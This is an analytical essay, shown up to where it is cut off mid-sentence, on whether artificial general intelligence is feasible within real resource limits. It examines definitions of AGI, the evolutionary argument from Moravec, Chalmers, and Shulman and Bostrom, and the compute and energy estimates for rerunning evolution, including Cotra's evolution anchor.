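# Can general intelligence be built within real resource limits? What evolution's success does and does not show

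## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or exceeds human performance across most or all cognitive tasks. The term dates from 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it in the early 2000s. At that time, most work in artificial intelligence (AI) aimed at single, well-defined problems such as speech recognition. Several large companies now name AGI as their goal, and some executives say the industry has already reached it.

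Biological evolution produced the human mind, so many people infer that human engineers can probably produce general intelligence too. This inference is the evolutionary argument. It has some intuitive force, but evolution had a planet and billions of years to work with, and engineers don't. How much this difference matters depends on what exactly one is asking about AGI.

### Possible, feasible, soon

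Debates about AGI often mix three questions. The first is whether AGI is possible in principle, that is, whether the laws of nature allow an artificial system to do what a human mind does. Most researchers think they do, because brains are physical systems, although the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both doubted it. The second is whether AGI is feasible in practice, that is, whether humans could build it with the energy, hardware, data and time they could devote to it. The third is whether AGI will come soon, which depends on money, politics and what people choose to build as well as on feasibility.

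A task can be possible in principle without being feasible. In chess, a program that followed every line of play to its end would play perfectly, and a student could write it in an afternoon. But Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10^120 possible games, and no computer that anyone could build would finish the search. Feasibility is also a separate question from timing. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He was wrong about the date, but his error is very little evidence about whether such machines can be built.

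The question is whether building general intelligence is feasible in practice. The phrase "could command" is a little vague. It includes chip factories and power stations that today's industry could build over some decades, but excludes engineering on the scale of capturing the Sun's entire output.

### What counts as AGI

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived, is near or is possible at all to people using different definitions without saying so. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. A system might count as AGI if it does most economically valuable work at human level, or only if it equals the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, or only if it changes society as much as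 the Industrial Revolution did. A machine could meet the least demanding of these definitions and still be far from meeting the most demanding, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether AGI is feasible.

Expert forecasts can change greatly with the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a 69-year gap between targets that sound fairly similar. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions, and that some of these disputes concern feasibility as well as timing.

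"General" and "highly intelligent" are separate properties. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) could barely stay coherent but could be asked to do almost anything. For this reason Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came years ago, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Executives have used the term more loosely still. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved. His standard was low, as Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money* shows, since it required only an AI system that could start a company worth a billion dollars, even briefly. When Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman made similar claims that September, neither gave a definition or a test, according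 to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

A more careful approach draws on how people are tested. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides cognition into ten broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and scores a machine on each, so that 100 percent means AGI. This is more precise, but the ten scores still have to be combined into one, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows that the result depends on how they are averaged. A system that scores 60 percent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an ordinary average of 54 percent but a geometric mean of zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking a root. If the missing ability is long-term memory, it is not obvious which result is fairer.

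### Tying the claim to tasks and a budget

The most explicit treatment of this problem comes from Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a theoretical paper of January 2026. Majumdar writes the claim that an agent A is an AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where T is a family of tasks, μ is a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance and B is a budget of resources. The agent must then meet nine conditions. The simplest is breadth: if one draws a task at random from μ, the agent must reach a performance threshold θ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the share of failures that the definition tolerates. Other conditions require that the agent learn new tasks from limited experience, transfer what it has learned, combine skills and judge its own chances of success.

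The budget belongs in the definition because ability depends on it. A person with a library and a free month can do things they couldn't do unaided in an hour. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that enough training data can produce skill at almost any given task, so skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, applies this standard to today's systems, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet.

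Majumdar proves that whether an agent counts as an AGI can change when the task distribution μ changes. The proof compares a world containing only a task the agent does well with a world containing only a task it does badly. The claim "A is an AGI" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies μ. The proof doesn't show whether the verdict would change between two realistic mixtures of human work, which is what one would want to know about an actual machine.

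Majumdar's paper also overstates a theorem about fragility. It says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy AGI status, but the proof mixes in a task that the agent fails, and that task's share must be larger than δ, the failure rate the definition tolerates. If δ is 5 percent, an agent that had no failures before loses AGI status only when more than 5 percent of the mix is replaced by something it cannot do. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the failure limit.

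The paper proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of using programs to analyse other programs. The proof assumes that at least one possible agent is an AGI, so it cannot show that AGI is impossible. An evaluator can still test a particular agent. If the list of tasks and the budget are both finite, the evaluator can in principle run the agent on every task.

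Majumdar's terms are still useful for making the definition at the head of this section more precise, since it leaves every index unspecified. A reasonable choice is to let T and μ stand for the cognitive work that people actually do, Π for the standard that competent people reach, and B for running costs that people could afford. Even then, Majumdar's budget covers only what an agent uses when it learns and acts. It leaves out the resources needed to find the agent's initial state, such as the weights of an already trained network, and these may be most of the resources that matter for feasibility. A human infant, for example, learns to speak from a modest amount of experience, but does so with a brain that evolution took a very long time to shape.

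### How evolution and training work

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. In 1977 a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major left finches with mostly large, hard seeds to eat. Birds with deeper beaks could crack them and survived more often, and the next generation had deeper beaks on average. The process has no goal or foresight. It favours traits that lead to more offspring in present conditions, and intelligence may or may not be one of them.

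An evolutionary algorithm imitates the process in a computer. Suppose that an engineer wants a program that makes a simulated four-legged robot walk:

1. Create a population of, say, 100 programs with random settings.
2. Run each one and score it with a fitness function, the rule that decides which variants leave copies. Here the score could be the distance covered in thirty seconds.
3. Keep the best twenty and delete the rest.
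4. Copy the survivors with small random changes (mutations), and perhaps mix the settings of two parents, until there are 100 programs again.
5. Return to step 2.

The computation required is roughly the number of individuals, times the number of generations, times the computation needed to test one individual. A thousand generations of this population would need 100,000 test runs, which takes little computation for a simple robot on a flat floor. The total grows quickly if each individual has a brain and a lifetime in a rich world. Digital evolution is variation and selection run on programs or simulated organisms. It includes systems in which the programmer writes no explicit score and the programs compete for memory or processor time.

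Most current AI systems are neural networks trained by a different procedure, gradient descent. A neural network is a large web of simple units connected by adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine the network's output for each input. Training starts with arbitrary weights and a measure of error. Gradient descent then calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

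A network with a single weight w shows the step. Its output is w times the input, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 6. With w = 1, the output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to w is −16. Multiplying the slope by a small step size of 0.05 gives −0.8, and subtracting that from w raises w from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error has dropped to 5.76. Repeated steps bring w close to 3, the right answer.

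An evolutionary algorithm would look for the same answer by trying random changes to w and keeping the better ones. The difference hardly matters with one weight, but with a trillion, gradient descent gets a direction for all of them from a single calculation, while a random mutation is almost certain to change most of them unhelpfully. However, gradient descent requires an error that varies smoothly with the weights. Selection requires only a ranking of the variants, so it can work on problems that have no gradient to follow.

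### Counting computation

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures a total, like kilometres, while FLOPS, with a final S, means floating-point operations per second and measures a rate, like kilometres per hour. Writers often confuse the two. For example, in a footnote about limits on training, Sarma and colleagues spell out the unit as operations per second, although the computation used to train a model is a total.

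As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary neural network takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of text would need about 10^26 FLOP, an order of magnitude that the largest training runs had reached by 2025. The table shows roughly how long different machines would take to do that much work at full speed.

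| Machine | Rate (FLOPS) | Total in one day (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good laptop | 10^12 | about 10^17 | 3 million years |
| One data-centre AI chip | 10^15 | about 10^20 | 3,000 years |
| 1,000 such chips | 10^18 | about 10^23 | 3 years |
| 100,000 such chips | 10^20 | about 10^25 | 12 days |

Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of full speed, so the time in the last row is closer to a month.

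### Resources and routes

Computation is one of four resources whose shortage can put AGI out of reach. Energy is another, because every operation uses some. Majumdar's budget lists computation, memory, samples, time and the use of external tools but leaves out energy, an understandable choice in mathematical work but a serious omission for anyone who has to build the machine. A third resource is data or experience, such as text for a language model or a world for an evolving creature to live in. Simulating a world takes computation, so a shortage of experience can become a shortage of computing power.

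Time is the fourth resource, and buying more hardware can save only a limited amount of it. A hundred thousand chips can test one generation in parallel, but the next generation cannot start until its parents have been selected. A process that needs many sequential steps may therefore take too long even with plentiful hardware.

The means of reaching AGI are also open. Engineers could try to produce a mind through digital evolution, or train one by gradient descent or a similar method. They could design one, writing its knowledge and rules of reasoning by hand, as Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out to do in 1984. Design needs comparatively little computation, but it requires an understanding of thought that nobody yet has and that none of the four resources directly measures. Engineers could also copy a brain by scanning it in detail and running a computer model of the result, which is called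 brain emulation. In practice, people combine these methods, since they design the networks they train and sometimes use evolutionary algorithms to improve the design.

This makes the burden of proof uneven. One route within real resource limits is enough to show that AGI is feasible, but a case against feasibility has to rule out every route, including combinations that nobody has tried. For example, a proof that repeating evolution would take too many resources would not rule out training, design or emulation.

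## The argument from evolution, premise by premise

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, gave an early version of the evolutionary argument. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he tried to explain why AI had made so little progress on seeing, hearing and common sense. He estimated that computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match a human nervous system at such tasks. He thought industry could close the gap in about ten years, and used biology to argue that the rest of the problem was manageable.

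Moravec treated design as a search through possible arrangements of parts. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of parts, but a designer who works in stages can avoid trying most of them. Suppose a device has 12 parts, each with 10 possible settings, which gives 10^12 combinations. Perfecting four subassemblies of three parts each takes 4 × 10^3, or 4,000, trials, plus some more to fit the subassemblies together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Moravec thought evolution had worked the same way, building proteins from amino acids, cells from proteins and animals from cells. He concluded that if nature has evolved something, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

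This principle is false if it refers to the technology of a particular time. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years, yet twentieth-century biochemists did not make one from simple chemicals. If the principle instead refers to what technology will eventually achieve, it assumes what Moravec needed to show. Working in stages also helps only if the designer can tell that a subassembly is good before the rest of the device exists.

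*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) is a short, sceptical note on an earlier essay by Moravec. It comes from the computer files of John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and probably wrote the note. It warns that the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. It also objects that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", so the fact that animals have neural networks does not show that machines need them. The evolutionary argument requires the reverse claim, that designers can build whatever evolution can produce. The note gives no reason to deny this, but if evolution and design differ at all in what they can produce, the reverse claim needs separate support.

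### Chalmers's two premises

Moravec went on making his case into the late 1990s. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a form that makes it easier to see what an opponent has to deny:

1. Evolution produced intelligence at the human level.
2. If evolution did this, then humans can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

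Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Defeaters are events or choices that stop intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war and a decision to ban the research.

Resource limits are hard to classify in this scheme. If building AI took more energy than humans could ever command, the shortage could count as a defeater, or it could mean that humans never had the ability to build AI. Chalmers notes in a footnote that either reading is possible, but in *The Singularity: A Reply* he counts resource limits among the defeaters. On that reading, his conclusion could be true even if AGI were infeasible in practice, because it describes only what would happen if resources did not run out. Anyone who uses the argument to show that AGI is feasible therefore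 cannot set resource limits aside as defeaters.

Chalmers supports the step from evolution to engineers by pointing out that evolution has no intelligence or foresight. Humans have both, so they should be able to get the same result much faster. He also lists possible objections, such as that evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. In response, he suggests adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the step to engineers more plausible, since it now starts from an ordinary physical process that did not depend on extraordinary luck. But it also makes the premise about evolution harder to support. Biologists have established that evolution produced human intelligence, but not that it did so without extraordinary luck, because the only planet they can study in detail is one where it succeeded.

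The commentator Arkady Plotnitsky objected that evolution might be too complex to imitate. Chalmers answered that engineers need only reproduce some relevantly similar process that also leads to intelligence, not evolution's actual history, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument that such a process would be simple enough. He gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" behind the argument from brain emulation, which starts from the brain rather than the process that made it.

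### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's premises leave open how engineers would go about it. They might learn from evolution only that the problem is solvable, or they might repeat the process itself. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, turn these two possibilities into separate arguments. The argument from problem difficulty runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
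2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.
5. So engineers will build it before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on computing power instead of the engineers' ingenuity:

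1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed in our evolutionary past, provided that the process was non-hard.
4. So evolutionary algorithms will before long match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence.

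Rerunning evolution's search doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, so someone with little faith in engineers' insight can still accept the argument from evolutionary algorithms. The argument from problem difficulty remains open to those who think a rerun would take far too much computation.

The conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty is slightly too strong, because it omits the "probably" in one of the premises. Uncertainty also accumulates across the three conditional steps. A reader who gives each step an 80 percent chance, given the steps before it, gets only about 51 percent for the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is a minimum, since engineers might build AGI even if one of the steps is wrong. Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the step from "not extremely difficult" to "before too long", which concerns timing more than feasibility, and they examine the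 other two.

### What "non-hard" means

Shulman and Bostrom explain the term with two scenarios. In one, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, small improvements lead from the first nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In either scenario, intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, so the fact that humans evolved does not show which scenario is true.

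Even if intelligence is non-hard in this sense, producing it may still take a great deal of time and computation. Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios concern how often planets produce intelligence, not how much each success takes. If nine out of ten planets like Earth produced intelligence after four billion years, the premise would be true, but engineers with some data centres and a few decades might still have no chance. Each version therefore needs a further premise to connect the resources a planet uses to those engineers have.

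In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, that premise is about computing power. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers could get enough computing power to repeat evolution, even after cutting out much of its waste, so they rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty. If intelligence was hard to evolve, repeating evolution would take far more computing power still, because a programmer might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success.

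The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on an unstated assumption that the same amount of optimisation should produce comparable results in a computer and in nature. But selection in a simulated world where thinking brings no advantage would be unlikely to produce thinkers, however much computation it used.

### Can engineers do what evolution did?

The argument from problem difficulty moves from evolution to engineers by claiming that whatever is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this claim rests on optimism about human problem-solving, which needs evidence from outside the argument. Too much optimism, however, makes evolution irrelevant, because if engineers can solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search, they will build AGI whether or not it was hard for evolution.

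Suppose, for simplicity, that difficulty is a single number. Let D be the difficulty of producing human-level intelligence, E the greatest difficulty that evolution on one planet reliably overcomes, and H the greatest difficulty that engineers can overcome with the resources they have. If intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then D ≤ E. If engineers are at least as capable as evolution, then E ≤ H, so D ≤ H and AGI is feasible. But the history of life provides evidence about E and almost none about H. If we knew that H was enormous, we could conclude that D ≤ H without using E. The argument is therefore useful only to someone who thinks engineers can match evolution but doubts they could solve a problem too hard for it.

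The claim that E ≤ H is harder to defend because difficulty is not really a single number. Engineers can plan several steps ahead and start again from scratch, which evolution cannot do, but evolution can test enormous numbers of variants in parallel without anyone having to understand them. Which advantage matters more depends on whether insight can produce intelligence or only massive trial and error can.

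Moravec's optimism about engineers came largely from the growth of computing power. In an exchange of comments with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson replied that a lack of knowledge might be holding back some fields of AI, in which case there would be no particular reason to expect AI to improve in step with computers. Chalmers likewise thought in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He conceded that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, but still gave human-level AI a better than even chance by 2100. Progress since then is the most obvious source of evidence about H, but the more directly it shows that engineers can build AGI, the less we need the argument from evolution.

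### What birds proved about aeroplanes

Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before humans managed it, and aircraft surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes. He also likened faster computers to more powerful engines. A flying machine with too little power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to build, he wrote, but with enough power even a shingle will fly.

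Birds are an existence proof of heavier-than-air flight, because they show by example that the laws of physics allow it. Serious sceptics about flying machines could accept this and still doubt that humans could build one. The nineteenth-century Scientific American article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* concluded that humans would not fly until someone found a material as strong and light as a goose quill. It ended by calling flying "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable", which is the distinction between possible in principle and feasible in practice. The astronomer Simon Newcomb later made a similar claim, quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

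The Wright brothers refuted Newcomb in December 1903 by flying a machine with a light petrol engine. They built it from wood and cloth and did not need anything like a goose quill. Birds could not refute him, because the heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms, which left open whether a machine could carry a person, and they fly on muscle, which engineers could not use as an engine.

The brain is a better existence proof than the bird in one respect, because it already does everything the machine would need to do, at the required scale. It runs on about 20 watts, and a person can learn a profession in a couple of decades. This shows that a physical system can have human-level intelligence with little energy and experience. But the brain is made of living cells, and its low energy use does not guarantee that a machine built from chips could run on as little.

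The existence of a brain also gives little information about how much searching it takes to find its design, and the size of evolution's search does not show how much engineers have to do. The history of flight gives optimists some encouragement here. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic who doubts that humans will soon build flying machines. The sceptic argues that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so engineers may have to evolve a large population of flying machines and learn from the crashes. But the Wrights needed only a few years, partly because they could test small wings in a wind tunnel before they built the full machine.

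But flight is only one case, and people choose it because engineers succeeded. Comparing AI with making a bacterium from simple chemicals, which nobody has done, would suggest a more pessimistic conclusion. Flight also depends on quantities such as lift and drag, which engineers could measure on a model and scale up to a full-sized aircraft. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for intelligence, so they cannot tell as easily how close a partial success has brought them to the goal.

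### How each version could fail

The table shows what would make each premise false, including the unstated assumption that optimisation in a computer gives the same results as optimisation in nature.

| Premise | Version that needs it | What would make it false | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence was non-hard for evolution | Both | Earth succeeded only through extraordinary luck | How often similar abilities evolved independently, and when the major transitions happened |
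| What is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers | Problem difficulty | The search needs trial and error on a scale that engineers cannot match, and insight does not shorten it | Progress in AI by other methods, and mathematical results on how hard the search is |
| Computers can repeat evolution's optimisation | Evolutionary algorithms | The computation exceeds any budget humans could command, even after engineers remove the waste | Estimates of the computation that evolution needed and of future hardware |
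| The same optimisation gives comparable results in a computer | Evolutionary algorithms | Simulated evolution levels off where natural evolution did not | What digital evolution has produced |

Both versions of the argument fail if intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, but only the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails if the computing power required is prohibitive. AGI could still be feasible in either case, because engineers sometimes find it easy to build things that evolution never produced. No animal has evolved a radio, but engineers were sending messages by radio within about ten years of Heinrich Hertz's first experiments with radio waves.

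## What it would cost to repeat evolution in a computer

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires computers fast enough to redo the work of natural selection within a human timescale. To estimate the speed needed, Shulman and Bostrom assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve, so that one planet's history is enough. They count only the evolution of nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because an engineer whose computers run on electricity doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, though that chemistry may account for much of evolution's work. Counting only nervous systems removes most of life from the calculation, since around 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single cells are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 humans.

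The estimate is based on the number of neurons rather than the number of animals because the fitness function is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation. To test a candidate mind, the computer has to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and acts.

### From insects to FLOP

The estimate has four steps:

1. Give each of the 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5. This makes 10^24 neurons. Honeybees have nearly ten times as many, but most small insects may have only a few thousand, so the figure is probably on the high side.
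2. Multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and small sea creatures. The total is now 10^25 neurons alive at any time.
3. Squeeze a billion years of evolution into a run of one year, so that the simulation goes 10^9 times faster than life.
4. Multiply by the FLOPS that it takes to simulate one neuron in real time.

The last number, the computing power needed to simulate each neuron, is by far the least certain. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. A model that divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin-Huxley, while a model that treats groups of neurons as units could take only 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron.

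Shulman and Bostrom put the result at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be about 10^34, a thousand times higher. That is the product of 10^25 neurons, a speed-up of 10^9 and 1 FLOPS per neuron. Getting 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, which is less than any model they mention uses.

These rates are for a one-year run. A longer run needs a lower rate but the same total, so totals are easier to compare with real training runs. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so we multiply each rate by that number to get the totals in the table. The last column shows how long training runs would take to reach each total if they started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and kept growing fivefold a year.

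| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Rate for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 | 21 to 23 |
| Very simple | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 | 25 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 | 30 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 | 34 to 36 |

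The starting point is roughly the published estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 and which was among the largest training runs up to then. The lowest total in the table is 600 trillion times larger. The computation used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the gap would close in log(6 × 10^14) / log(5), or about 21 years. Training runs in 2026 have probably been larger, but a starting point ten times higher would shorten the wait by less than a year and a half.

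Shulman and Bostrom were much more pessimistic. The fastest supercomputer of their day, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. They concluded that even a century of progress at that rate would not be enough. This is clearly right for the corrected low figure, which is 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the K computer and so about 120 years away. For the figure they printed, a century would have been almost exactly enough. Training computation has grown faster than computers have improved because companies have also bought many more chips and run them for longer. They can't keep up that pace for 21 years because they would run out of energy long before then.

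### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used several quantities from biology, which she called anchors, to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the amount of computation that all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Training would take that much if human designs and training methods were about as efficient as natural selection.

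Cotra puts the first neurons about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. She takes the typical ancestor to be about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, and gives it 10^4 FLOPS. With 10^21 such animals alive at a time, the total is

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS = 10^41 FLOP.

The humans alive today, at 10^15 FLOPS each, would together perform nearly as much computation per second as all those worms. But there were far fewer humans for almost all of history, so Cotra leaves them out.

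Cotra's 10^41 is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, though they counted insects and she counted worms. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends heavily on how much computation is allowed per neuron. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra in effect allows about 30 FLOPS per neuron for a worm, compared with about 10,000 for a human. Applying the human figure to Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would raise the total to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP. The human figure is also a guess. Estimates for one human brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOPS, according to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft review by Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt.

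The two reviewers also find the anchor hard to take seriously because much less computation has already achieved so much. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by one estimate. By Cotra's figures, the ancestral worms together performed that much computation in two seconds. The comparison suggests that gradient descent on human text achieves far more per operation than natural selection did with worms, though it doesn't refute her estimate of how much computation animal brains performed.

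Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a 10 percent weight in her forecast, which was centred on the 2050s. That date no longer seems plausible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Some readers still treated the anchor as an upper bound, reasoning that a computer that repeated everything evolution did would surely get the same result. The forecaster Nuño Sempere found this persuasive until he looked at how Cotra had arrived at the figure.

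### Bodies, worlds and failed planets

A brain's activity depends on what the animal sees, eats and runs away from, so a computer that reruns evolution has to simulate those things too. Sempere, in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* (2022), compares this with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose training required a simulated board as well as a neural network. Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, adds that the simulated brains would need bodies, with senses to receive information and limbs or other organs to act on it. Neither critic could say how much computation this would add.

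Cotra had noted that running a video game takes roughly as much computation as running the AI that plays it, and she expected the AI to continue to need more computation than its environment. She also thought that some abstract mathematical worlds might take very little computation to run and still be demanding enough to produce intelligence. Sempere was not satisfied with this. A reader of his post argued that the AI might well need more computation than its environment in the kinds of training then in use, but that this was much harder to justify for a rerun of evolution.

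Another reader estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate the environment. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres. If simulating brains takes 10^25 FLOPS, about half as much again would give every 10-by-10-metre square its own 10^12 FLOPS, roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card. That is enough for detailed physics, and an engineer could reduce the total by leaving out empty regions. But animals, water and air move between squares, so the processors would have to exchange information constantly. The result also depends on which animals need a detailed environment. Divided among 10^21 worms, the computing power for the environment comes to only a few thousand FLOPS for everything around each worm, and giving every worm its own modest graphics processor would raise the total ten-million-fold.

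The table gives the cost of various worlds over Cotra's 10^16 seconds. It excludes the brains, which cost 10^41 FLOP on her estimate.

| Simulated world | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One copy of the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 |
| The weather of the whole Earth, at the detail of an early-2000s supercomputer model | 5 × 10^27 |
| A graphics card for every 10-by-10-metre square | 5 × 10^40 |
| A graphics processor for every worm | 10^48 |
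| One operation per second for every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

The weather figure is about 80 times lower than the one Ahuja and Schmidt give. They assumed that the supercomputer would take a day to simulate a day, but by their own data it took only 25 minutes. In any case, a weather model doesn't include the food that simulated animals would need.

The figure for atoms comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The blogger argues that neurons have no special status in evolution, since selection acts on whole organisms and a failing heart can kill an animal just as a poor brain can. The estimate therefore multiplies 10^28 atoms per person by 10^10 people, by a million to include other life and the environment, and by 10^16 seconds. The post gives the result as 10^70, but these factors multiply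 to 10^60, and Ahuja and Schmidt also suspect a typing error.

Even 10^60 is far too low for a faithful simulation of atoms. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, which alone would add 15 orders of magnitude. The count of 10^44 atoms is also too small for a whole planet, since the oceans contain about a thousand times as many. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with long experience of writing simulators, says that each additional 1 percent of realism requires far more than 1 percent more resources. He suspects that perfect realism would require infinite resources.

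Shulman and Bostrom agree that full physical detail is out of reach, but think it very unlikely that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. A world designed to reward abstract reasoning could need less computation and work better. Engineers could also avoid simulating physics by giving the evolving programs robot bodies in the real world. But robots have to operate in real time, so repeating important stretches of evolution might take millions of years, even if someone could build robots that survive and reproduce in the wild.

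Both estimates also leave out planets where evolution failed, because they count only the history of one where it succeeded. Ege Erdil, whose notes Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, put the correction for this at no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47 FLOP. He also argued that no correction might be needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence arose within the last ten million years. His upper limit depends on a particular model of how often civilisations arise. If success were as rare as in Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario, no computer could do the extra computation required.

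Cotra's number may be a fair estimate of the computation that animal brains performed. It is an upper bound on the computation needed to rerun evolution only if simulating the environment takes little computation and the evolution of intelligence on Earth did not require unusual luck.

### The energy bill

A current data-centre chip performs about 10^15 FLOPS and uses around a kilowatt, including some of the equipment around it, which works out to 10^12 FLOP per joule. The newest chips are several times more efficient on low-precision arithmetic. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the lowest total for a rerun, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, would take 3 × 10^29 joules. The world uses about 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) of energy a year, so the rerun would use as much energy as the world would use in 500 million years at its present rate. The Earth takes about 75,000 years to absorb that much energy from sunlight.

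Chips will improve, but physics limits how far. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

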